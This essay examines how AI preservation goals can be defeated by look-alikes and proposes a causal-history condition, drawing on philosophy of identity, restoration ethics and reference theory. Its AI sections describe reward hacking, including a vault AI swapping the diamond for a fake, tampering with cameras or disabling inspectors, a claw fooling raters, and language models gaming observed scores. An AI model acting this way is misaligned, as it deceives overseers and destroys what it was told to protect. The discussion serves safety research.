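# Protecting a structure by its causal history: continuity and provenance in an AI's preservation goals

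## Preservation goals and the problem of look-alikes

A preservation goal is an instruction to keep a particular thing in existence, such as a specific forest, animal or painting. People give such instructions to wardens, zookeepers and museum staff, and could give them to AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. A warden told to "keep this forest standing" understands that felling it and planting a similar one would not satisfy the instruction. An AI system pursues whatever rule its designers use to score the outcome, and that rule may not require that the original forest survive.

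A preservation measure is a rule that scores how far a protected structure still exists. The easiest kind to write is a description-based measure, which uses only the properties a thing has now, such as its shape, composition or appearance on camera. This kind of measure fails when the original is replaced by a look-alike, a thing that fits the original's description but did not develop from it. If the look-alike is good enough, the score stays at its maximum even though the original is gone. One proposed remedy is to count the structure as preserved only if the later thing is causally continuous with the original, meaning roughly that the original lasted or grew into the later thing without a break.

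### Why a search for high scores finds look-alikes

Descriptions work well in ordinary life. A wood that looks the same on Tuesday as it did on Monday is almost certainly the same wood, because making another wood look like it would take enormous work and nobody has a reason to do it.

A strong optimizer, meaning a system that compares a great many possible plans and carries out the one with the highest score, can supply that work. Even if only a tiny share of plans end in a look-alike, the optimizer will choose one of them if it scores highest. Look-alikes can score better than originals because they can be easier to preserve. Forests burn and become infested with beetles, and thieves want diamonds but not glass copies. If the score is the chance that the description will still hold in fifty years, a replica may score higher than the original. If the two tie, a side benefit, such as the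 price of the felled timber, determines which plan the optimizer chooses.

AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, but badly by the real standard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong optimization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022: a proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) strictly above another that is strictly better by the true standard. A description-based measure is hackable in this sense if one available plan destroys the original and installs a sturdier replica. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the definition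 is weak, because it does not determine how well or badly the agent's final policy performs.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid-based puzzles. Some of the puzzles keep two scores, one that the agent observes and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one. Not every model showed this gap; Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts withheld the purpose of the task, so part of the gap may exist because the model didn't know what the designers wanted. On a different puzzle, stating the goal helped one model a good deal but still left it far from the best score.

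The training results are more telling. Smaller open models showed no such gap between observed and hidden scores before training. After reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the observed score, a gap opened in both of the two-score puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao used for training. In one, the largest model scored about 40 observed points and roughly 25 hidden ones.

### The diamond vault

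The standard statement of the problem for a physical object comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from theft.

The system's learned predictor takes the camera's images and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People look at the predicted images and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, a search procedure looks for the action sequence that this model rates highest, and the vault carries it out. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, and people judge only the result, as it appears in the predicted images. The system has no rule about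 the diamond itself.

Two kinds of plan defeat this arrangement. The vault may swap the diamond for a convincing fake, so that a properly working camera shows an object that looks like a diamond. Or it may tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever is on the pedestal. A tamper-proof camera would prevent the tampering but not the swap. A hardness test would catch a glass fake, but not a second real diamond of the same cut.

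Christiano and colleagues thought that adding sensors, the obvious response, was sensible but not enough. Cameras that watch one another are harder to fool, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position. A human inspector is also a sensor, and in the worst case the researchers considered, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

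A modest version of the camera failure had already happened in a laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others in which people watched a simulated robot claw from a single viewpoint and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only seemed to be holding it. The researchers could fix this by adding visual cues for depth because they could see what had gone wrong, but the vault's owner may not be able to see it.

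The 2021 report looked for a solution in the predictor itself. To foresee what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must in some sense register the hacking, and the report is named for the problem of getting it to report such facts. Telling a real diamond from a replica by the cause of its appearance is a related question about what the AI represents. The three authors hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center held a prize contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem remained unsolved afterward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from this problem, though it can cite work that found directions in a model's internal activity that track whether a statement is true. A general signal for truth would help the vault's owner only if the predictor also kept track of which diamond is which.

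### A forest plot of 1,000 trees

A diamond is easier to protect than a forest in one respect, because it hardly changes. A protected plot might contain 1,000 trees (600 oaks, 300 beeches and 100 birches) that together hold 400 tonnes of carbon. An agency might reasonably score the plot's survival in any of three ways, and all three can give a perfect score even after someone has felled the plot.

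| Description | How a plantation satisfies it | How a simulation satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Species counts: 600, 300 and 100 | Planters put in the same numbers of each species | Software writes the expected counts into the survey records |
| Canopy image: closed, irregular crown cover | Planted trees close over, with uneven spacing | A generated image replaces the one from the drone |
| Carbon stock: 400 tonnes | Any trees will do, once they are big enough | False height readings produce the right estimate |

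The plantation corresponds to the fake diamond and the simulation to the tampered camera.

Present-day monitoring already has the plantation problem, though no AI is trying to cause it. The tree-cover data on Global Forest Watch, a public monitoring site, include both natural forest and wood-fibre plantations. Google Research's *Separating natural forests from other tree cover with AI* reports that satellite-based models struggle to tell the two apart, and presents a map with 10-metre resolution that does so with 92.2% accuracy. That accuracy is good for mapping the world as it is, but it would offer little protection against a planter who could test layouts on the map's model until it misclassified one as natural forest.

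National totals can also hide the exchange. FAO (2025), the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, puts the world's forests at 4.14 billion hectares, including planted forest. According to DevelopmentAid's *Global deforestation slows but forests remain under pressure, FAO says*, naturally regenerating forest shrank by 324 million hectares between 1990 and 2025, while planted forest increased in every region and now covers about 312 million hectares. A measure that used only total area would subtract the planted gain from the natural loss.

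One could combine the three descriptions, then add the position and age of every tree, the insects, and the fungi in the soil. Each addition makes a look-alike harder to produce, and a long list may be enough to stop an ordinary cheat. But a capable system may find easier ways to produce one. Even a complete description of the present would fit both the original and a perfect copy, so it could not distinguish them.

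A description can also exclude the forest it was meant to protect. After thirty years, an undisturbed plot will have lost some birches and gained some oaks, so it will no longer match its survey. An AI that must keep the numbers at 600, 300 and 100 would have to weed out young oaks and bring in birches from a nursery, gradually turning the forest into a garden.

### Being the same and being alike

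Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same". Two neighbours whose cars are exactly alike have the same car in the sense of qualitative identity. A couple who share one car have the same car in the sense of numerical identity. Neither kind guarantees the other. A perfect replica is exactly like the original but is a different object, and a grown oak is numerically the same tree as the sapling it no longer resembles. Someone who asks for the protection of *this* forest normally cares about numerical identity, but a description-based measure can check only likeness.

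A complete description settles numerical identity only if it includes a thing's history. On a principle that goes back to Leibniz, things that share every property are one thing, but those properties include where a thing came from. A good enough fake that replaces the diamond on the pedestal has the same shape and location, and differs only in its past. A measure limited to present properties would therefore give the same result for both.

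Most published measures of what an AI leaves undisturbed are not designed to track numerical identity, meaning whether something is the original or a look-alike. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) has the agent preserve its own ability to pursue a range of other goals. Such an agent would incur no penalty for replacing a forest with a plantation if that ability stayed the same.

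*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) comes closer. Its agent moves around a grid where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The safety score measures how far cells of the protected colour would have to be shifted to turn the actual arrangement into the one that would exist had the agent done nothing. A new cell takes the colour of the majority of its parents, so colour is a crude mark of descent. If the agent destroys a green pattern and builds the same shape from cells of its own colour, the green cells are still missing. But the score would not change if two identical green patterns swapped places. Wainwright and Eckersley also reserved the score for testing and warned against training on it, because agents would then adapt to the test. Their experiments therefore do not show how well a mark of descent holds up when an agent is trying to defeat it.

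A designer who wants numerical identity has to express it in terms of the AI's world model, the internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict and plan. A person's picture of the vault includes the diamond as an item with a location. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that instead has an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. No entry stands for "the diamond", so somebody has to work out which patterns of entries amount to it. The same problem can arise in a running system after an ontology change, which is a change in the basic kinds of thing that the world model represents. If an AI starts with trees and later reasons in terms of molecules, its instruction to protect 1,000 trees may no longer refer to anything definite.

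### The history condition

The remedy is the history condition, under which a later thing counts as the preserved structure only if it is causally continuous with the original. This means that an unbroken chain of stages leads from the original to the later thing, and each stage produces the next in an approved way.

Nursery trees fail the condition however well they match the survey, and so does a second diamond. The plot that has lost its birches meets it. The condition can add to a description but cannot replace one, because a heap of ash is also causally connected to the forest that burned. It also relies on terms that themselves need to be defined, especially "original" and "approved".

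The nearest published precedent for this idea is an appendix to the vault report, where Christiano and colleagues write that their core interest is "the causal history" behind the fact that people look safe on camera. If someone replaced a chair with an identical one at 7:05, an AI that explained the likeness by saying the chair had stayed there would be plainly wrong, whatever one thinks about the identity of chairs. They apply the same reasoning to a strawberry. It may be unclear whether some arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, but one can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant came from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They offer this as an informal standard for judging an AI's answers and do not turn it into a score.

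Forest mapping offers a small practical hint of the same idea. *Global Natural and Planted Forests Mapping at Fine Spatial Resolution* used how often each patch of forest was disturbed between 1985 and 2021 to find examples of planted and natural forest for training its classifiers, because the two kinds differ in that history. The resulting map was 85% accurate.

The full condition is a reconstruction from the philosophy of identity, the theory of biological function, the study of provenance in art and archives, and AI safety. Nobody is known to have built a preservation measure around it or tested it as a whole.

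## Whether a perfect copy would be a loss

The history condition is worth having only if the world loses something when a perfect copy replaces the original. Environmental philosophers took up this question in the early 1980s, when mining companies were offering to restore landscapes after mining them.

### Elliot's argument from origins

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) gives the best-known argument that such an offer falls short. It begins with a company that wants to mine beach dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes have value in themselves, but the company promises to rebuild them and says the loss will therefore be temporary. Elliot calls the claim behind this promise the restoration thesis, which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now.

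Real restorations usually disappoint, but Elliot assumes a flawless one to isolate the question of value. He concedes that the thesis would seem to hold if the dunes mattered only for their species, rock formations and fine trees. An opponent of the thesis therefore needs a feature that no engineer can replicate. Elliot proposes naturalness, by which he means being unmodified by human activity.

An engineer may object that two exactly similar places must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that this begs the question, because it assumes that only a place's present features can affect its value. He then describes three cases in which origin seems to matter. In the first, a council wants to lay sewer pipes where his sculpture stands. The sculpture is too fragile to move, so the council's engineer offers a replica that no expert could distinguish from it. Elliot would not accept the replica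 as full compensation, and his reluctance is only partly about money. In the second, he is given a Vermeer for his birthday, but his pleasure fades when he learns that it is an exact replica of a painting that no longer exists. In the third, he learns that a carving he treasures was made from the bone of someone killed for that purpose, and he no longer values it as he did.

The bone carving is weaker support than the sculpture and the Vermeer. It suggests that a terrible history can spoil an object, but a defender of copies could accept that and still deny that a harmless copy is worth less. Elliot concludes only that there is a prima facie case that origins explain part of the value of some things. He writes that what matters about wilderness is "its causal continuity with the past", which is almost the wording of the history condition.

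Elliot thinks a forest can be given a good deal of protection without losing this continuity. Declaring a national park prevents damage to the old forest, whereas replanting repairs it. An AI that kept fires and loggers away from a forest would likewise be preventing damage.

Elliot would also lose something if someone secretly swapped his Vermeer for the replica, even if he never found out. He makes the same point with John, a wilderness lover whom other people deceive in three ways. First, a machine gives John the experience of a hike. Then captors leave him in a plastic forest. Finally, he walks through a real forest that people have planted over a strip mine, with the species that grew there before. Elliot ranks the planted forest far above the plastic one, but John still has less than he wanted. Even a forest that grew back unaided would fall a little short, because the mining interrupted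 its continuity with the earlier forest.

Elliot says in a note that a restored environment can have less value than the original and still have some. Tall trees and a diversity of species are still worth having, and other considerations may outweigh any lost value. He even advises environmentalists to argue first that restorations fail in practice, since that argument appeals to people with very different values.

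Elliot's argument does not clearly justify protecting one particular forest. He says he values a forest for being of a specific kind, with a certain kind of causal history, but another ancient, untouched forest has that kind of history too. His argument explains why a plantation would be a poor substitute, but it does not clearly explain why a second ancient forest would be. An instruction to preserve *this* forest forbids both substitutions.

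### Repair, honesty and domination

Andrew Light, who defends ecological restoration, accepts for the sake of argument that origins matter but thinks forgery is the wrong comparison for much restoration. Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, develops a distinction from his earlier paper, *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*. He calls restoration malicious when someone offers it to justify destroying a place, and benevolent when it repairs past harm and cannot serve as an excuse for that harm. The mining company's offer is malicious in this sense, while volunteers who replant an abandoned mine are acting benevolently.

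Light compares benevolent work to mending a painting. A road accident damages the middle panel of a three-panel work, and a restorer repairs it. The panel still joins the outer two. Light argues that the value belongs to the whole painting, since otherwise one would have to value each brushstroke separately.

Light then finds a problem with his own comparison. After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972, the Vatican reattached the fragments it could and rebuilt the rest from a plaster cast. The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguished reattaching original pieces from adding new ones, which he argued can destroy the value a work has from its origin. Light agrees and admits that most ecological restoration seems to add new pieces, so a benevolently restored forest would lack some of the original's value. But he thinks the difference may be only one of degree, especially where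 people clear invasive plants or revive soil microbes and let the place recover by its own processes.

Light imagines a mad curator who takes a cast of the *Pietà* so that he can knock off the Madonna's nose, get the statue through a narrow door and then give her a new nose. An AI that recorded every tree in a plot so that it could fell the plot and rebuild it would be doing the same thing. The curator's new nose might be identical to one that an honest restorer made after a real attack. Applying a rule based on Light's distinction would therefore require finding out why the damage happened, which no one could do by inspecting the finished object.

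A different reply is that a restoration should not mislead people about the past. Hourdequin and Havlick (2013), in *Restoration and Authenticity Revisited*, find two complaints in Elliot: that people have interrupted the landscape's natural genealogy, and that the restored landscape hides what happened to it. They reject the first but keep the second, holding that a restored landscape is inauthentic when it deceptively obscures critical parts of its history. Their cases are former military lands that now look natural and may mislead visitors about their past. On this view, secretly swapping the diamond in the vault would be wrong, but there is no obvious reason to object to a truthfully labeled replica.

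Eric Katz's position is stricter than Elliot's. In *The Call of the Wild* (1992), Katz holds that nature has value to the extent that human technology has not modified it, and that a restored ecosystem belongs to an artificial world. Hettinger's *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature* quotes him calling restored nature "an artifact created to meet human satisfactions and interests". In "The Big Lie", Katz objects to the act of restoring as well as its result, because he thinks the act expresses a wish to dominate nature. Lecture notes on the essay, *Eric Katz, "The Big Lie"*, report that he compares restoration to hiding a stained carpet under furniture.

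Katz's position is hard to hold consistently. According to a further set of notes on the essay, he can accept a clean-up for people's benefit but apparently not for nature's own sake, since on his account the clean-up makes the place more artificial. Taken strictly, his view would also count against much ordinary protection, such as cutting firebreaks, which Elliot's example of the national park allows. Ladkin argues that restoration escapes the charge of domination if people work alongside nature, aim at the health and diversity of the land, learn from the land and respect its own tendencies.

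### Does only the present count?

The engineer's objection still has supporters. Capdevila-Werning and Spaid, in *What's so authentic about restoration?*, are surprised that some philosophers still prefer an original to a copy its artist has approved, even though almost everything old has been restored to some extent. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's norm of authenticity is often arbitrary and rests on a fiction everyone has agreed to. If she is right, the high price of originals is poor evidence that they are worth more in any deeper sense.

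Even if only welfare matters, a perfect copy could still be a loss. If welfare consists of pleasant experience, secretly replacing the forest with a flawless copy leaves its admirers no worse off, though it may kill the animals living there. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, John has lost something, because he wants there to be a wilderness, not just to feel as if he were in one. Elliot objects that both views give a reason to protect the forest only when people's pleasures or preferences favour it.

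### Cohen's case for what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason to protect this forest rather than another equally old one. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. One ground is particular value, where a person values something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount or type of value in it. Another is personal value, which depends on a special relation between the thing and the person, as with a family ring. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given. The bias is not absolute, so a large enough gain could still justify a replacement, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

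One objection to Cohen's bias is that a person who follows it will turn down real improvements. A critic can also object that loyalty to one's own friends is a fortunate human trait but a poor general principle, especially for things to which nobody has a personal connection. Another response tries to absorb Cohen's examples into a theory that simply adds up value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that such a theory can explain many of them by counting historical significance as a source of value in its own right. But if history is one more valuable property, enough value of other kinds can always outweigh it, whereas Cohen's bias applies even when the replacement would bring the higher total.

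### Experiments on originals and duplicates

Psychologists have tested how widely people share Elliot's reaction to the replica sculpture. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed young children a machine that could supposedly copy any object, though a hidden assistant actually supplied the matching items. The children were less willing to accept a replacement for a toy or blanket they were attached to than for another favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children, aged three to six, refused to let the special object be copied, and most of the others wanted the original back.

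In a second study, six-year-olds thought a copy of a metal goblet was worth the same as the original when they heard that the goblet was special because it was silver. When they heard that it had belonged to the Queen, they tended to value the original more. Whether they preferred the original therefore depended on what made it special. With animals, the question is partly whether the mind is copied too. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to copy a live hamster, and five- and six-year-olds thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories.

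*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments with adults, based on imaginary cases. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes one in which 180 people valued two paintings of the same covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. This is awkward for any simple appeal to causal connection, because the first painting helped cause the second only when the second was a copy, and people valued the copy less than the painting made by coincidence.

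In another of the experiments, 256 people read about someone making either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the artist had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, but this made far less difference for furniture. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly as a creative performance and partly because of "contagion", the belief that an object takes on a special quality from someone's touch. *The Mind in the Object* offers a competing account and reports studies of symbolic objects in which neither touch, scarcity nor creative performance could explain the values people gave.

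Forests have no artist, so a study that included natural objects is more useful here. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a perfect duplicating machine. Each person rated the original and the copy of one object. The scores below are averages out of 100 that combine ratings of the object's market price, how much the person wanted to own it and whether it belonged in a museum.

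| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous artist's painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The two groups differed over the painting and the sweater, and for the sweater the Indian respondents' gap between original and copy was not statistically significant. They broadly agreed about the bone and the rock, whose copies scored a little over half as high as the originals. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 609 new people and asked only about price, although this time Indian respondents did value an original celebrity sweater above its copy. However, the price scale stopped at the original's stated market value, so nobody could price a copy above that.

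In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) surveyed 199 people online and 286 visitors to a museum exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries, which computer-controlled looms had woven in several copies. Some participants learned how the tapestries were made before rating them, and others only afterwards. This difference in timing was too weak a treatment, so the researchers relied on correlations instead. In both settings, people who felt that the tapestries carried something of Perry also rated them higher as art. Believing that the tapestries were unique was associated with higher ratings only online. Chan, Jin and colleagues, in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, planned what may be a stricter test of contagion, a replication of a 2011 study of celebrities' possessions, but not of the art experiments.

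These findings cannot prove that originals are worth more. Newman himself made this point about a later study of duplicated paintings. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, he said the results concern how people think about the value of originals. The preference may even be a mistake if it rests on a belief in invisible essences. Recognising an original also differs from wanting it. Frazier and Gelman showed 112 children and 119 college students pairs of authentic and non-authentic objects, and at every age participants chose differently when asked which object belonged in a museum and which they would like to own.

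The experiments are better evidence of what people mean when they give an instruction. Someone who asks an AI to preserve a painting probably means the original, and the AI can respect that without first deciding whether the preference is wise. But a designer could not use these studies to set a single figure for how much less people value a copy, because the answers varied with the object and between the two countries.

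### What the copy would be worth

Suppose an AI cuts down the plot of 1,000 trees and builds an exact replica, down to the fungi in the soil. Katz would say the replica had none of the forest's natural value, however useful it was to people. Someone who counts only present qualities would value it as much as the forest. Elliot would say it was worth something, but less than the forest. Light would condemn the plan without having to call the new trees worthless, and Hourdequin and Havlick would want to know whether the AI had hidden what it did. Cohen could grant that the replica was as good as the forest, or better, and still say that the AI should have left the forest alone.

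Giving the copy partial value may not protect the original. Suppose the replica is worth 80% as much as the forest, and has a 95% chance of lasting fifty years against the forest's 70%. If the forest's value is set at 100, the replica's expected value is 76 and the forest's is 70, so a system that maximises expected value would replace the forest with the replica. A designer who agrees with Elliot would need to give copies a much lower weight in the reward, or add something like Cohen's bias against making the exchange.

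## Fixing which thing is protected

A rule that favours originals over copies needs a way to tell the AI which thing is the original. The anchor is the act or record that picks out, at a stated time, the particular thing to protect. A description makes a poor anchor because a look-alike may also fit it and it may have been wrong from the start. Philosophers of language faced the same problem with proper names, and around 1970 some concluded that a name can pick out its bearer without describing it.

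### Names that do not describe

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) argues against the view that a name stands for whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt really did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with it. On the description view, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they would plainly be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

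On Kripke's alternative, a name starts with an "initial baptism", as when parents name a baby or an astronomer points at a star and names it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. The actual chain of use determines who the name refers to, even if a speaker misremembers where he heard it. Kripke offered this as a better picture rather than a finished theory, because some causal chains don't preserve reference. For example, a chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children who use the name probably don't mean him.

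A baptism can use a description, provided the description serves only to pick out the thing at the start. Kripke's example is Neptune, which Le Verrier may have named before anyone had seen it, as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. If something had knocked Neptune off its course a million years earlier, it would not have caused those irregularities, but it would still have been Neptune. An anchor such as "whatever caused these camera readings at noon on this date" can work in the same way. If the owner later moves the diamond to a dark drawer, where it causes no readings, it is still the thing to protect.

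Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of stuff in *The meaning of ‘meaning’* (1975). He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the seas hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about "water", yet one was talking about H2O and the other about XYZ, because that was what each had around him. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", the word covers whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and finding out what that is may take a great deal of science. But if the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker will want to withdraw the definition. Similarly, if a thief swapped the diamond at 11:50, an anchor set at noon protects a fake, so the owner needs an agreed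 way to cancel the anchor.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, separates two readings of a definition by pointing. In a slightly simplified form, where W is any possible world, they are:

- x is water in W if x is the same liquid as the sample that the speaker points to *in W*.
- x is water in W if x is the same liquid as the sample that the speaker points to *in the actual world*.

Putnam defends the interpretation that mentions the actual world. The choice of interpretation matters for an AI that plans, since each plan leads to a different possible future. Suppose the anchor is "whatever causes the camera's readings", and the AI identifies that cause separately in each imagined future. A plan that puts a glass copy in front of the camera then makes the copy the protected object. If the AI identifies the cause only once, as of a past date in the actual world, no plan can change the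 answer.

### The strawberry and the webcam

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, poses the corresponding problem for machines in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, on Arbital, a website he founded. A teacher shows an AI various objects and labels some of them strawberries, but the AI receives only pixels from a webcam. The teacher is labeling objects in the world that are nearby causes of those pixels. The AI may instead learn that the pattern of pixels is the strawberry, and it could then achieve its goal by holding a picture up to the webcam. A causal goal concept refers to the cause of the sensory data.

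Yudkowsky proposes a toy version of the problem, which he still considers difficult. A researcher would have to produce a program that

- has a causal model of its environment;
- can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of raw sense data;
- can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- is able to fool its own senses or make fake objects;
- pursues only the causal version of the goal even so.

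Without an opportunity to cheat, a program that sought strawberry-like pixels might behave exactly like one that sought strawberries. A simulated robot claw that had such an opportunity learned to block the camera's view.

A program could pass this test and still be unsafe in the diamond vault, because any strawberry will satisfy a goal about strawberries. A test for preservation would also need to let the program swap the target for another genuine specimen at a small gain. The program passes if it leaves the target where it is.

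### When atoms stop being basic

Even if the AI forms a concept of the diamond and not just of its image, that concept may refer to nothing after the AI's ontology changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits Peter de Blanc with first defining this problem, in 2011. If an agent's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) refers to objects in its old ontology, the agent cannot score anything in the new one until it translates the function.

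Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which Pärnpuu attributes to Yudkowsky, works through an example. An agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems a safe choice because it has such a crisp definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's designers know classical physics as it stood around 1900 and nothing of nuclei. They let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number, which for carbon is 6, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent scores an action *a* by its expected amount of diamond:

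score(*a*) = Σ P(*u*) × D(*u*, *a*)

Here *u* is a possible atomic universe, P(*u*) is the probability the agent gives it on the evidence so far, and D(*u*, *a*) is the number of type-6 atoms in *u* bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms if the agent does *a*.

Then the agent finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. A human chemist would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would go on counting diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. The agent in the example cannot attempt it, because every universe it can consider consists of indivisible atoms. It settles on the simplest such universe that would produce its data, which contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to make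 more diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It is not obvious what it would then do, but the diamonds in our world would no longer count towards its score.

Nobody would now build an agent on the physics of 1900, but Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise well before any AI discovers new physics. For example, the agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Rebinding can also force the agent to decide what to value. Once it knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14 as carbon.

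An anchor to the cause of particular readings may survive such a change better than a definition does, because the old readings are data that any new model has to explain. The new model must contain something that produced the image at noon, whether that is made of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet, but it need not contain any type-6 tokens. The anchor also avoids the question about carbon-14, since the diamond on the pedestal already has whatever isotopes it has. Arbital lists "the causes of pictures of diamonds" among the possible ways of binding a goal to a model. It suggests restricting the agent to explicitly causal models, so that there is a cause to look up. If the agent could use any program that predicts the webcam correctly, its designers would not know where in the program to look for diamonds.

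The anchor would not have helped the agent in the example. As far as that agent can tell, the giant computer caused the readings, so the anchor would lead it to the computer. A causal anchor helps only if the new model is roughly right about what exists. Arbital also describes a risk it calls "Christiano's hack". If an AI is advanced enough to model distant superintelligences, they could simulate many AIs like it, so that the most probable cause of its sense data would be whatever they chose.

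An unsigned comment on the Arbital page objects that the whole difficulty comes from trying to define a diamond by hand. The commenter argues that a system that learned what "programmer" means from experience would still mean the same people by it when its theory of physics changed, and would only revise its beliefs about what they are made of. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. The objection is persuasive for kinds of things, where a system can learn from many examples. It is weaker for one particular diamond, which may differ from another only in where it has been.

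### Which of the causes?

Even with a correct model, "whatever caused the readings" could refer to many things. The diamond caused the image at noon, but so did the lamp, the lens and the diamond's front face.

Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen 2024) quotes the classic statement by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny. Someone points at an echidna and introduces a word for that kind of thing. The animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and the pointing does not determine which kind the word names. Names for individuals raise the same problem. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić 2019) describes Devitt's favourite example, a cat called Nana. The person who names her may see only part of her as she peers around a corner, so something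 must explain why "Nana" names the whole cat rather than the visible part or the cat as she is at that moment. Similarly, an AI that took its anchor to be the visible face of the diamond could grind away the back and report that it had protected the diamond.

Devitt and Sterelny answer that the namer must think of the cause under some general term, such as "animal" or "material object". They were reluctant to say so because it brings descriptions back into a theory designed to do without them. Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged more to psychology than to philosophy.

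Others have tried to use causes alone to settle what a word refers to. Max Deutsch argues that if hot acid shatters a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Likewise, a man in a forest says "I dub this an elephant" because the thing is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that many properties make a difference to any effect. The beaker's shape and the thickness of its glass also mattered, and the man would have said nothing if he had not noticed the animal, or if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe. Several causes can jointly break a beaker, but a new word needs one thing to stand for. Reinikainen proposes looking for the property that explains the others. For example, being a cat explains why an animal has whiskers and hunts, not the other way round. This is plausible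 for observable kinds such as cats or water, but it doesn't help an AI choose between a whole diamond and the front half of one.

A designer doesn't need to keep the theory purely causal, and can write "the whole solid object on the pedestal that caused these readings". But "solid object" belongs to the current ontology, and the next model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Every word added to the anchor to exclude a wrong cause also needs a counterpart in the new ontology. Reinikainen raises a related objection to Devitt and Sterelny, that if naming always requires a true description, it is hard to see how the terms in the first description got their meaning.

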